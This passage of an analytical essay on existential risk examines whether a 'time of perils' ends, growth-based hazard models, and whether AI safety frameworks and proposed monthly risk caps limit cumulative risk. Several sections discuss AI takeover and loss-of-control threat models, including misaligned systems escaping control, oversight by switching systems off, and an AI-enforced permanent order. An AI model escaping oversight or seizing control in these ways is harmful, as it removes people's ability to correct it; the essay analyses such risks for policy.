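The first part is the gain during the dangerous period, which is always less than one century. The second part is nearly all of the value when the danger is short. It multiplies the extra chance of surviving this century by the chance of surviving the other dangerous ones and by the value of the safe future that follows. For r at 20% and a cut of a tenth, Thorstad gives these values, in centuries:

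| Post-peril risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The largest figure, 160, follows from a short calculation. A 10% cut in this century's risk adds two percentage points to the chance of surviving the century. There is an 80% chance of surviving the next, so the cut raises the chance of reaching safety by 1.6 points. Safety at a risk of 0.01% per century is worth about 10,000 centuries, and 1.6% of that is 160. (Both versions of Thorstad's text give 160 for a post-peril risk of 0.1%, but his table and formula give 16 for that rate.) If the danger lasts fifty centuries, the chance of reaching safety is about one in 70,000, and the cut is worth no more than in the Simple Model.

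Thorstad illustrates the difference with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, she should do a great deal to improve her odds, because a long life may follow. If it lasts a year, she is almost certain to die whatever she does, so she would do better to make her remaining time as happy as possible.

Under his formula, pessimists have the stronger case for acting when the danger is short. The second part of the value is greatest when r, the risk per century during the danger, is 1/N, where N is the number of centuries the danger lasts. For a danger that lasts two centuries and a post-peril risk of 0.01%, a 10% cut is worth about 20 centuries if the risk is 2%, 160 if it is 20%, and 250 if it is 50%. For a danger that lasts fifty centuries, the cut is worth most at a risk of 2%, and even then only about 7.5 centuries.

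People who doubt the hypothesis can't ignore it. Someone who gives its most favourable form a one in ten chance, and otherwise expects a 20% risk for ever, should value the 10% cut at about 16 centuries, nearly all of which comes from the one in ten chance. Ord made this kind of argument in reply to Thorstad, and it has the same weakness here, since somebody has to justify the one in ten.

In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report for Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán objects that centuries are too long a unit for a debate in which people expect powerful AI within years. He replaces the constant rates with yearly risks that can follow any pattern, and lets the benefit of a policy last for any length of time. For example, a law restricting the computing power used for AI might reduce the risk for only five years, until a new government repeals it.

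In one of his cases, the universe ends after 10,000 years. The risk is 0.2229% a year for the first hundred years, which adds up to 20% for the century, and 0.01% a year after that. Halving the risk for the first five years is worth as much as about 29 years at today's value. If the higher rate lasted for all 10,000 years, the same policy would be worth only two and a half. A short-lived law can therefore do lasting good, but most of its value comes from a later safe period that the law does nothing to bring about.

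### Judging a danger that ends

How much the choice of period matters also depends on how long the danger lasts. The table uses an illustrative risk of 1% a year while the danger lasts and one in a million a year afterwards.

| How long the danger lasts | Risk over an 80-year life that starts now | Risk over an 80-year life that starts in 200 years | Total risk over 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
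| 20 years | 18.2% | 0.008% | 19.0% |
| 100 years | 55% | 0.008% | 64% |
| 500 years | 55% | 55% | 99.3% |
| Always | 55% | 55% | practically 100% |

When the danger lasts 20 years, a newborn's lifetime risk is almost the same as humanity's total risk over 10,000 years. People who judge by the lifetime and people who judge by the whole future then get nearly the same number, though they may still disagree about how bad extinction would be. When the danger lasts 500 years, the newborn's risk is 55% and humanity's total is close to 100%. Judging by the lifetime gives the same risk for a danger of 100 years as for one that never ends, because both last longer than the newborn's life.

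Even the first row does not give a total for all time, because its risk stays at one in a million a year, and the post-peril risks in Thorstad's table never fall either. Anyone who judges strictly over all time needs a risk that keeps falling or an end date, not just a low, constant risk.

A temporary danger changes a yearly standard least, because that standard ignores later years. But the yearly cap can be set to decline. If it starts at 0.5% and falls by 5% every year, the total risk never exceeds about 9.5%. Officials would need to know only the current year's cap and risk. But they would have to keep tightening the cap even after decades without a disaster, when the pressure to stop would be strongest.

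Nye argues instead that we owe future generations roughly equal access to important values, including "equal chances of survival", but not the complete absence of risk. Taken literally, this test has the same weakness as a lifetime limit. A constant danger would pass it, because every generation faces equal odds. Garwin's declining risk, which totals 5%, gives later generations better odds than the present one, and Nye thinks people can "live moral lives" with that probability. His test therefore makes more sense as a minimum, under which nobody may leave their successors with worse odds than their own.

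### Buying permanent safety

People sometimes defend taking a high risk now on the grounds that it will bring safety later. This argument works only if taking the risk is what ends the danger. If the danger would pass anyway, the extra risk achieves little or nothing, and if the danger would continue regardless, the extra risk just adds to the total.

The time-of-perils figures show how much depends on this. Suppose the danger is 20% per century and falls to 0.01% once the peril ends. Humanity could take a one-off gamble that might kill everyone but, if it succeeds, may end the danger at once. The table gives the highest chance of killing everyone at which the gamble still increases the expected length of the human future.

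| Without the gamble | Success always ends the danger | Success ends it half the time | Success never ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger lasts for ever | 99.96% | 99.92% | 0 |
| The danger ends by itself after two centuries | 36% | 22% | 0 |

The top row is a good reason not to rely on expected length alone, because few people would accept a 99.96% chance of extinction for any prize. Accepting such a gamble is the recklessness that Beckstead and Thomas described. The difference between the rows still matters to anyone who gives expected length some weight. Someone who assumes the danger will otherwise last for ever can justify almost any gamble, so that assumption needs at least as much evidence as the claim that the gamble will work. The table also leaves out the option of waiting and taking the same gamble later at better odds, which would lower every limit in the first two columns.

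Nuclear weapons are a simpler example. If keeping a deterrent carries a 1% risk of catastrophe a year, each further year brings the same risk again. Accepting that risk can be reasonable, but it can't be defended as a way to reach permanent safety unless the extra time helps end the danger. Abolishing the weapons might be dangerous too. Nye warns that steps by one side that the other doesn't match could embolden aggressors and make war more likely. If abolition carried a one-off risk of 10% and then ended the danger, it would be safer than a constant 1% a year for anyone looking more than about eleven years ahead. It would never be safer than Garwin's declining risk, which adds up to 5% over all time.

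Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to surgery also depends on the operation curing the disease. If each new generation of AI is another risky operation, every developer can claim that the next system is the last dangerous step.

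## Is there good reason to expect the danger to end?

A developer who calls the next system the last dangerous step has to believe that danger from technology can end. Sagan and Parfit both believed it could. Sagan thought the danger came from people gaining power without wisdom, and that they would destroy themselves if this continued. Parfit later called the present the "hinge of history" and thought humanity would survive its most dangerous period if people acted wisely for the next few centuries. Ord calls that period the Precipice. In his account, it began with the first atomic explosion in 1945 and will end in either catastrophe or lasting safety.

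Few people who held this view argued for it at length. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner remarked that the claim had been "defended surprisingly little, for its importance". It needs a good defence because the risk would have to fall a very long way. In the most favourable case in Thorstad's table, the risk drops 2,000-fold, from 20% per century to 0.01%, after only two centuries. Thorstad also notes that pessimists blame the present danger on powerful new technology, and future technology will probably be more powerful still. By their own reasoning, the risk should rise unless something else changes.

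### Wisdom

Ord compares humanity to a young person who has yet to acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. A group can have qualities that its members lack, so humanity as a whole might become more patient even if the average person doesn't. Thorstad's main objection, in *High risk, low reward*, is that Ord doesn't explain why these virtues should grow, or how they would cut the risk so far and so soon.

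Thorstad considers whether political unity could end the danger. He looks at countries with at least 5% of the world's population, although only China and India are that large. If a government cares only about its own citizens, and they make up a twentieth of humanity, it has a twentieth as much reason to prevent extinction as a world government would. Uniting the world would therefore make prevention at most twenty times as important as it already is to such a government, far short of 2,000 times.

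This calculation probably misses the main benefit of unity. Governments keep nuclear weapons mostly because their rivals have them, and a united world would have no rivals. Unity could therefore reduce the risk of nuclear war by much more than a factor of twenty. But nobody has shown how the world would unite within a century or two. Patience has a similar problem, since voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are. The hope that humanity will become wiser is reasonable but isn't evidence that the danger will be brief.

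### Wealth

Economists have a more developed argument. Pollution often rises as a poor country industrialises and falls once it is rich, because people who already have plenty will give up some income for clean air. This pattern is called the environmental Kuznets curve. Aschenbrenner applied the idea to extinction in a draft he posted as *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), and he and Trammell later rebuilt the model. With simpler symbols, the hazard rate in their December 2024 version is:

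hazard per year = k × A^a × x^b

A is the level of technology, measured by how much people could consume if they spent nothing on safety. They consume a share x of that amount and give up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning dangerous products. The constants k, a and b are all positive, so better technology raises the hazard and giving up consumption lowers it.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration, a is 1 and b is 2. If technology doubles and nobody reacts, the hazard doubles. If people instead keep their consumption at the old level and spend all the extra output on safety, x halves and the hazard falls by half. The hazard can fall this way only because b is larger than a. Otherwise, catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell to zero.

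A planner chooses x at each moment to maximize welfare over time, and may discount the future at any constant rate. While people are poor, extra consumption matters so much that the planner gives up none of it for safety, and the hazard rises with technology. Once people are richer, they have more to lose and need extra consumption less, so the planner starts giving some up for safety and the hazard falls.

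The hazard falls fast enough to make long-term survival possible only if the coefficient of risk aversion, which also determined most of the results in Jones's models, is above 1. At the best choice of x, the welfare gained from consuming 1% more equals the welfare lost from the extra hazard, and that loss is proportional to the hazard times the value of the future. When the coefficient is above 1, the gain from 1% more consumption shrinks steadily as people get richer, while the value of the future levels off. The hazard must therefore shrink steadily too, and its sum over all time is finite. When the coefficient is exactly 1, the hazard falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is time. Its sum then grows without limit, so catastrophe is certain eventually, as it is with the revolver that gains one chamber each century. When the coefficient is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant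 level, and catastrophe is again certain eventually.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner took a coefficient of 1.5 and yearly growth of 2% as central estimates from the economics literature, and used Stern's figure of about 0.1% a year for the present hazard. With these values, the hazard rises to about 0.18% a year in the middle of this century and then declines, and humanity has about a 65% chance of never suffering a catastrophe of its own making.

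That is good news for our species' survival, but the danger doesn't end quickly. In this simulation, only about a third of the remaining cumulative hazard comes in the next hundred years. The table shows how fast the hazard falls once the decline is well established, using the same growth rate and values of a and b.

| Risk aversion | Yearly fall in the hazard | Time for the hazard to halve | Time for a 2,000-fold fall |
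|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.4% | 170 years | 1,900 years |
| 2 | 0.7% | 100 years | 1,100 years |
| 3 | 1.0% | 70 years | 760 years |

Wealth therefore supports a gradual decline over many centuries, but gives little support to Thorstad's two-century version. A gradual decline also makes reducing risk valuable. Because the total hazard in the simulation is finite, cutting this century's hazard by a tenth would raise the chance of lasting indefinitely by about one percentage point. If AI raised growth to 10% a year, the times in the table would all be a fifth as long, because they are inversely proportional to growth.

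### Does faster growth make the world safer?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that if the hazard depends only on the level of technology, faster progress lowers the total risk by shortening the time spent at each level. In their simulation, jumping ten years ahead today would raise the long-run chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, although the yearly hazard would be higher just after the jump. Stopping progress would make catastrophe certain in the long run, because the hazard would stay fixed at a level above zero.

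They give a counterexample to their own conclusion about speed. If safety improves over time regardless of technology, then speeding up technology alone can turn a finite total risk into certain catastrophe. Laws, treaties and public understanding may well work this way, since people need time to negotiate and to learn from accidents. The conclusion applies only when everything that affects the hazard speeds up together, or when governments respond to faster progress as the planner would.

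Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument also assumes that the danger comes from having a technology. If it comes from developing the technology, as with step hazard, faster development could raise or lower the risk. In the abstract of the December 2025 version, they conclude more cautiously that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". So someone could accept their argument against stagnation and still think that AI is developing too fast.

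### Objections to the growth model

Thorstad called the wealth argument one of the best for the time of perils, but he had two main doubts about Aschenbrenner's 2020 draft. One was that consumption drives the risk in the draft, whereas pessimists mostly fear technologies such as AI and engineered diseases. *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 3*, a forum post on the draft, replies that ideas in research papers do no direct damage, and that the danger comes when somebody builds what they describe. The later model partly answers the objection by making the hazard depend directly on technology. A harder problem is that the hazard falls in the model because a society can choose not to use what it knows. That works for a nuclear reactor, but once instructions for making a lethal virus are widely available and cheap to follow, society as a whole no longer makes the decision.

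Safety measures can also be dangerous. Thorstad's example is technology for deflecting asteroids, which Ord thinks might do more harm than good because somebody could use it to steer an asteroid towards the Earth. The model rules this out by assuming that giving up consumption always lowers the hazard. Aschenbrenner himself warned in the abstract of an early draft that an eventual catastrophe may be impossible to avert if risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and safety research has rapidly diminishing returns.

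Thorstad also doubted whether people would spend the optimal amount on safety. Protection from extinction benefits every country, so each would prefer the others to pay. Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, made a similar criticism of the 2019 draft, arguing that it assumed away most of the problem by treating safety policy as a single decision by the whole world.

Suppose that, in the later model, twenty equal countries each choose their own safety spending and count only the losses to their own people. With the same equations and parameters, they would start spending on safety about a century later than the single planner, when the yearly hazard had reached about 1.6% instead of 0.18%. The chance of surviving indefinitely would drop from 65% to about 2%. This calculation is rough, and real governments sometimes cooperate, but the model's optimistic result depends almost entirely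 on assuming that they do.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, about a century after the hazard peaks, the planner gives up roughly 70% of potential consumption for safety, although people are still twice as rich as they were at the peak. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, or roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the total, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of safety work with other aims. Low spending today doesn't refute their model, since in the simulation it isn't yet worth giving up any consumption. They admit that this lack of early spending is an unappealing feature and say that a small change to the equation would remove it.

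*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that an AI's values might become fixed before people realise that growth is raising the risk. A richer society might then want more safety but have no way of getting it.

### Space and better defences

If people lived on several planets, a single disaster would be less likely to kill everyone. For example, if ten settlements each had an independent 20% chance of dying out per century, the chance that all ten died out in the same century would be about one in 10 million. The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that settling space is humanity's only viable way to survive in the long term, and Sagan thought every surviving civilisation would have to do so.

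The calculation fails if the same danger can reach every settlement. If a tenth of the 20% came from such dangers, the risk would not fall below 2% per century however many settlements there were. Thorstad argues that the worst dangers are of this kind. An AI that had taken over the Earth would be unlikely to leave a few colonists on Mars alone, and someone who could release a pandemic on Earth could probably send the disease to Mars. Settlements around other stars would have more warning, because nothing travels faster than light, but people would take many millennia to reach those stars.

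Settling space would help most against asteroids, volcanoes and other natural disasters, which are a tiny part of the danger. Ord puts natural risk over the next century at one in 10,000 and total risk at one in six. He doubts that settling space would end the time of perils, and other critics think it could increase the risk by causing wars.

Shulman expects much more from defensive technology. In a comment later reposted in the debate over Thorstad's work, he argued that the risk of extinction will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries. Cheap sensors, barriers and sterilisation could protect people from engineered diseases. Advanced technology could let neutral countries survive a nuclear winter, and local manufacturing could let a region rebuild after a disaster without distant suppliers. He also lists space settlement as protection against local disasters.

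These suggestions about what technology could do are reasonable, but Shulman does not estimate how much each would reduce the risk. Most would help people survive a war or a disease but would do much less against an adversary that plans around them, such as a hostile AI. His case therefore depends heavily on the last part of his list, which concerns AI.

### An AI that keeps the peace

Bostrom suggested in 2014 that advanced AI could end the danger by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. Thorstad sets this argument aside in a footnote because the questions it raises are too difficult to settle in one paper. That is reasonable, but the omission is large, since many of the pessimists who think AI is the main danger also think it is the most likely way to end the period of danger. Thorstad's objections therefore weaken the other arguments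 for the hypothesis but don't address the one its supporters may rely on most.

In Shulman's version, aligned AI systems block threats from misaligned ones, and AI police enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. He expects the world to keep moving between unstable arrangements until it reaches a stable one. This resembles Hellman's diagram, in which the world eventually enters one of two states that it can never leave. Extinction is also stable, so his argument, like the diagram, doesn't establish which stable state comes first.

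An AI could plausibly keep an arrangement going for much longer than any human institution has. People die, and their successors want different things, but a computer system can copy its instructions exactly and check the copies against each other. Suppose each copy has an independent 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a year, and the sound copies repair the others every year. The chance that at least two of three copies are corrupted in the same year is about one in 3,400. With nine copies, the chance that at least five are corrupted is about one in 80 million. Adding copies can therefore reduce some kinds of risk very quickly, but it doesn't help with a mistake in the original instructions, because every copy would contain it.

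The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that AI safety would have to work forever without a single failure, which he thinks is impossible. He is right if the chance of a fatal failure stays above some fixed level greater than zero every year. But safety doesn't have to be perfect if the risk keeps falling fast enough, as in the example of the revolver with doubling chambers. Many failures are also not fatal, and people or machines can learn from them, so the main question is whether the risk would keep falling.

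*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, gives reasons to doubt that the danger will end. One way they discuss for humanity to survive a few thousand years alongside very powerful AI is oversight, in which people reliably detect systems that want to destroy humanity and switch them off. Every method of oversight depends on something that can fail, such as a human supervisor or an off switch, and over thousands of years even small risks add up. To keep the total risk below 10% over 5,000 years, the average yearly risk would have to stay below about one in 47,000.

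AI could help to make AI safer, but Cappelen and colleagues expect periods of safety and danger to alternate. A new ability may appear that existing safeguards can't handle, creating a dangerous period until researchers catch up. If one such period came every century and carried a 5% risk of catastrophe, the chance of getting through fifty of them would be about 8%. If each were a tenth less dangerous than the one before, the chance would be about 60%. The argument from fluctuation is therefore weaker than it looks, because the risk could keep rising from time to time even if the peaks got lower.

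Cappelen and colleagues' point about incentives is harder to answer. As long as AI systems seem safe, developers will keep making them more powerful, and may trade a little control for a lot of capability. One company's safe system therefore doesn't stop another company from building a dangerous one. A worldwide ban on more powerful AI could prevent that, but it would have to last for thousands of years. Accidents have sometimes turned people against a technology, as the *Hindenburg* disaster did with airships, but they note that no such reaction has shaped a technology for a thousand years.

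Shulman's stable order is meant to solve this problem. His AI police would be aligned, so people would not have to outwit them for ever, and they could stop anyone from building a rival. But to do that, they would need more power than any government has ever had, over everyone and without end. If the wrong people controlled them, or their goals were slightly wrong, nobody could correct the mistake. *AI acceleration*, a newsletter article, cites Ord's description of a "world in chains", in which a totalitarian regime keeps absolute control for ever. Ord counts this as an existential catastrophe because it would permanently end humanity's potential, even if humanity survived.

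A stable order could bring the risk of extinction close to zero while shifting much of the danger to the time when it is created. If such an order were certain to arise and had a one in four chance of being a permanent tyranny, the existential risk would be 25%, even if extinction became impossible afterwards. The possibility of a stable order is probably the best argument that the danger will end, since it at least offers a way for a very low risk to last, but it is a much weaker argument that the danger will end well.

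### How much confidence is enough?

None of these arguments establishes the time of perils hypothesis, but its defenders say they don't need certainty. In reply to the post *The discount rate is not zero*, Shulman said its argument depended on more than 99% confidence that humanity won't reach a lasting safe state. He thinks humanity is more than 50% likely to reach one. He cites the economist Martin Weitzman, who showed that the lowest plausible discount rate dominates over very long periods, just as the lowest plausible hazard rate does.

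His point applies to Thorstad's argument too, and the arithmetic largely supports it. In Thorstad's most favourable case, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries, against a tenth of a century if the danger never ends. Giving the favourable case a probability of only one in 1,600 therefore doubles the value of the cut. If the post-peril risk is 0.1% per century, the probability needed is one in 160. To dismiss the hypothesis, someone would have to be extremely confident that it is false, and the weaknesses in the arguments above don't justify that much confidence.

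Shulman's reply requires believing that the present danger is high and will end, which is different from being unsure whether our world is dangerous or safe. Suppose there is an even chance that the risk is 40% per century for ever or 0.01% per century for ever. The average risk this century is about 20%, and there is a 50% chance of a long, safe future, lasting about 10,000 centuries on average. Multiplying these together makes a one-tenth cut in this century's risk look worth about 100 centuries. But the cut lowers the risk mainly in the dangerous world, which has no long future to protect, and hardly at all in the safe one. Its true value is a tenth of a century in either. To use the reply, a person has to believe that a world as dangerous as they think ours is could become safe, which is a stronger claim than that ours may be safe already.

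Reducing the risk and imposing it also need different amounts of support. The earlier one-off gamble might kill everyone or might immediately end a danger of 20% per century. The table gives the highest acceptable chance of killing everyone when nobody knows whether the danger would end by itself, again judged by the expected length of the human future. If the gamble neither kills everyone nor ends the danger, the future continues as it would have without the gamble.

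| Chance that the danger would end by itself after two centuries | Success has a 10% chance of ending the danger | Success has a 50% chance of ending the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 88% |
| 50% | 18% | 51% |
| 90% | 7% | 27% |

By this measure, a 10% chance of ending the danger could justify a 59% chance of killing everyone. The same arithmetic that justifies spending money on safety for a small chance of ending the danger also justifies taking an enormous risk for it. Anyone who accepts the spending but rejects the risk needs a reason other than the expected length of humanity's future.

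It is reasonable to demand much stronger evidence before gambling that the danger will end than before paying to reduce the risk. If the danger turns out to be permanent, people who paid to reduce the risk will have lost some money but given everyone alive a better chance of surviving the century. People who took the gamble will have risked everyone's lives for nothing, mostly without their consent.

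Even someone who cares only about expected length would often do better to wait. At a risk of 20% per century, a ten-year delay carries about a 2.2% chance of catastrophe, so waiting is better if ten years of research could cut the gamble's risk from 10% to below 8%. The table also shows that the people most confident that humanity will become safe have the least reason to gamble. A developer who cites Shulman's sensors, barriers and sterilisers as grounds for optimism is arguing for a lower row of the table, where the acceptable risk is smallest.

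## Do present and proposed AI rules limit the total?

Current rules for AI developers don't address the total risk from a series of models. Most call for testing one model at a time, and few give a probability for the harm they cover. Some recent proposals do use numbers, such as a 1% cap on existential risk per company per month. But companies could obey that cap for years while the total risk kept growing.

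### One model at a time

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies promised to set thresholds at which they would consider a model's severe risks intolerable unless adequately reduced. Most of the resulting safety frameworks define these thresholds by what a model can do. If tests show a model has a dangerous ability, the company has to add safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical levels for abilities in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model is Critical for cyberattacks if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that in August 2026 the company could not rule out that its Astra model had reached this level. It confirmed the classification in September. The next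 model will face the same test, however much risk Astra and earlier models have already added.

OpenAI requires its safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" severe risks, and in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) it promised stronger requirements for meeting that standard. The company defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But it doesn't make clear what probability of such harm it would accept, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). That study scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. None of the companies expressed the risk it would tolerate as a combination of probability and severity.

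Google DeepMind ties its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but defines neither "heightened risk" nor "severe harm". It sets no criteria for acceptable risk from misalignment, the danger behind most published estimates of AI takeover, and describes its capability levels for misalignment as exploratory. xAI gives a figure for misuse, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but none for loss of control.

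Some frameworks do mention time, mostly as a schedule for testing. The South Korean company Naver, for example, evaluates its models every three months or whenever their performance increases sixfold. OpenAI's framework also has a threshold for AI self-improvement, which a model crosses if, for several months, it helps to produce a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. This measures how fast AI is improving, and converting it into a risk per month would require further assumptions.

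Total risk cannot be calculated from a framework that gives no probability or period. Two companies could both comply fully with such frameworks while one imposed a total risk of 1% over ten years and the other 30%.

Some frameworks also let a company compare its risk with that of its competitors. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, the company might lower its safeguards if another developer had reached the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. OpenAI has a similar clause. This argument is reasonable for misuse, since a terrorist needs only one helpful model and a second adds little risk. It fails if each company's systems could escape control independently, because the fifth company then adds as much risk as the first.

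According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, earlier versions of Anthropic's policy matched each capability level to a set of safeguards, and the company committed to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. A rewrite in February 2026 dropped the unconditional promise to pause. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on a safety roadmap and published risk reports, and provides for external review. Since April, a trust that helps choose the company's board has been able to request such reviews, according to Anthropic's log of changes.

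In its first risk report under the new policy, Anthropic assesses its AI systems together, one category of catastrophe at a time. This is better than testing each model separately, because all the models in use at once contribute to the state hazard. But each report covers only the risk at the time of writing. Readers could add up the risk across reports only if each one gave a probability and a period. Outside assessments have the same gap. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published a risk report on AI companies, but the AI Futures Project points out that it contains no numerical estimates of risk.

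The law mostly relies on these company documents. California can fine large developers up to $1 million each time they breach their own frameworks. In Europe, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires a framework that meets set criteria. Under the code, each company defines its own levels of acceptable risk, mainly by capability, and judges its models against them. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to explain how it meets both sets of rules, but kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation.

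California's law applies to catastrophes in which a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It sets no limit on the probability of such an incident and no period over which to measure it. A company with a vague framework is also less exposed to the law's fines, because it has promised less.

### Expected harm per year

Because the companies' thresholds differ so much, outsiders can't easily compare them. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to translate them into a common unit. For cyberattacks, they chose the extra harm that a model would be expected to cause in a year, measured in dollars. For each type of attack:

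expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The extra harm is the difference between this figure with the model and without it, added up over all types of attack. The researchers then multiply the total by a number that depends on who can use the model. It is 1 for general public access, less than 1 for vetted customers, and possibly more than 1 if anyone can download and modify the model.

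Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. To keep the extra harm from a highly capable model below $1 billion a year, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what it would be with public access. This implies that releasing the model to everyone would add about $67 billion in harm a year. The researchers stress that these figures are illustrative and rest largely on their own assumptions. They also acknowledge that the $1 billion benchmark comes from the California law, which applies it to a single incident rather than to a year of attacks.

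Yearly expected harm covers a stated period and is easy to add up, since $1 billion a year for thirty years is an expected $30 billion. This measure works well for losses that a society can absorb and recover from, but less well for catastrophes. A limit on it treats thousands of ordinary thefts totaling $1 billion a year the same as a 0.1% yearly chance of a trillion-dollar collapse, although the collapse has a 9.5% chance of happening within a century.

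Anterola and colleagues base their lowest threshold on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, not on the dollar figure. A model reaches the threshold if it completes the attack at least once within a fixed computing budget. Only two of the models they list had done so, both released in April 2026. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. This test also applies to one model at a time. If five companies each passed an audit at $1 billion a year, the total could be from about $1 billion, if the same criminals switched between models, to $5 billion.

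For biological weapons, the researchers found too little evidence to propose a number. For AI systems that automate AI research, they propose measuring whether a model breaks the existing trend in the rate of AI progress, but they do not estimate any harm.

### What experts wanted in 2024

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The experts agreed that someone should check AI systems against thresholds at regular intervals (an average of 1.41) and whenever a company releases a new version (1.30). It makes sense to do both, because regular checks can catch a state hazard that grows while a model is in use, and checks on new versions can catch a step hazard. But each check only compares the present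 system with the threshold, so a company could pass every check for twenty years without anyone adding up the risk.

The experts were much less keen on thresholds set as numerical values or ranges. Support averaged only 0.62, and almost a third of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed. On average, the experts were exactly neutral about a strict rule against releasing any system above a risk threshold, mainly because nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. They also worried that companies would play down risks to stay below a limit (an average of 1.44).

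They rejected a single threshold for unacceptable risk (−0.67). They preferred different thresholds for different harms, and a lower level below which nobody would have to do anything more (0.91). Between the two levels, companies would have to keep reducing the risk unless the cost was grossly out of proportion to the benefit (0.90). That duty could affect the long-run total more than the thresholds, because it would lower the risk year after year, while a fixed threshold lets the risk stay the same. The size of the reduction would depend on what regulators count as too costly.

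The survey has two weaknesses as a guide to policy. It took place in autumn 2024, before most of the systems now causing concern existed, and Schuett and colleagues note that its wording may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

The experts did agree that governments shouldn't rely only on the amount of computing power used to train a model when judging whether its risk is unacceptable (1.20). The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 training operations to decide which general-purpose models need closer scrutiny. The threshold applies to each model separately, so a company that trains a dozen models just below it isn't covered by those rules, whatever their combined risk.

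### One per cent a month

The AI Futures Project's proposal is more precise about probability and time. It suggests, as an example, that the US government could require companies to "incur less than 1% existential risk per month". Several outside assessors, with the same access as employees, would estimate each company's risk for a stated future period, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates. The table shows the total risk if every company reaches its 1% limit and the companies' risks are independent.

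| Companies | 12 months | 18 months | 30 months | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 17% | 26% | 45% |
| 3 | 30% | 42% | 60% | 84% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% | 78% | 95% |

The group had three companies and a takeoff of about 18 months in mind, and the 42% is close to its target of 40%. But the cap does not limit the number of companies or months. If a government kept the cap and let two more companies join, the 18-month total would rise from 42% to 60% without any company breaking the cap.

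The totals would be lower if the companies shared weaknesses. If one hidden flaw meant that either all three failed together or none did, the 18-month total could be as low as 17%. Disagreement among the assessors can also lower the total. Suppose half of them put every company's monthly risk at 0.1% and the other half at 1.9%, because they disagree about how hard it is to control advanced AI. The average is 1%, so all three companies comply. But if one side is right about all three companies, and each side is equally likely to be right, the 18-month total is about 35%, for the same reason that averaging an uncertain yearly rate overstates the long-run risk.

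The AI Futures Project notes that the cap would be higher than 1%, since the monthly risk might be uneven. A limit that companies could still meet near the end of a takeoff would be loose at the beginning. If the government set the cap at 2% a month and all three companies used it in full, the total risk over 18 months would be 66%.

The group calls its own threshold "enormously high" and compares it with the aviation limit of one in a billion per flight hour. A risk of 1% a month is about one in 73,000 per hour, nearly 14,000 times the aviation limit, and the failure would be far worse than a plane crash. The group defends the number by arguing that a full-speed takeoff would be much more dangerous and that the US can't slow down indefinitely without losing its lead over China. The US government could relax the limit if China accelerated. The 1% is therefore an estimate of how low a country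 could push the risk in a race, rather than a judgment about how much risk is acceptable.

It is also hard to tell whether the assessors are right. If three companies each ran a true risk of 1% a month for 18 months, the chance of no catastrophe would be 58%. If the true risk were 3% a month, the chance would still be 19%, so 18 months without a catastrophe would be weak evidence about the true risk.

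The AI Futures Project itself lists several other weaknesses. Companies would pressure the assessors, and a government could use subjective risk estimates to punish a company it disliked. A limit on near-term risk also gives companies little reason to do safety research that helps only later, and it may not cover dangers that a company creates now for other people to face later. For example, a developer whose model is easy to steal might pose little risk itself this month while helping a careless competitor catch up.

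Unlike limits on computing power, the proposal rewards companies for being safer. A company that chose a less efficient but more controllable design would use up less of its limit, and could move faster when it had good evidence of safety.

### A ceiling with a deadline

A company can always meet a monthly limit by slowing down, but a rival might then overtake it. Gan therefore studies two promises together. A risk ceiling limits the monthly hazard, and a deadline requires each level of capability to arrive within twelve months of when it would at full speed. In the main example, the ceiling is a hazard of 4.92% a month for the industry, or about 1.6% for each of three companies.

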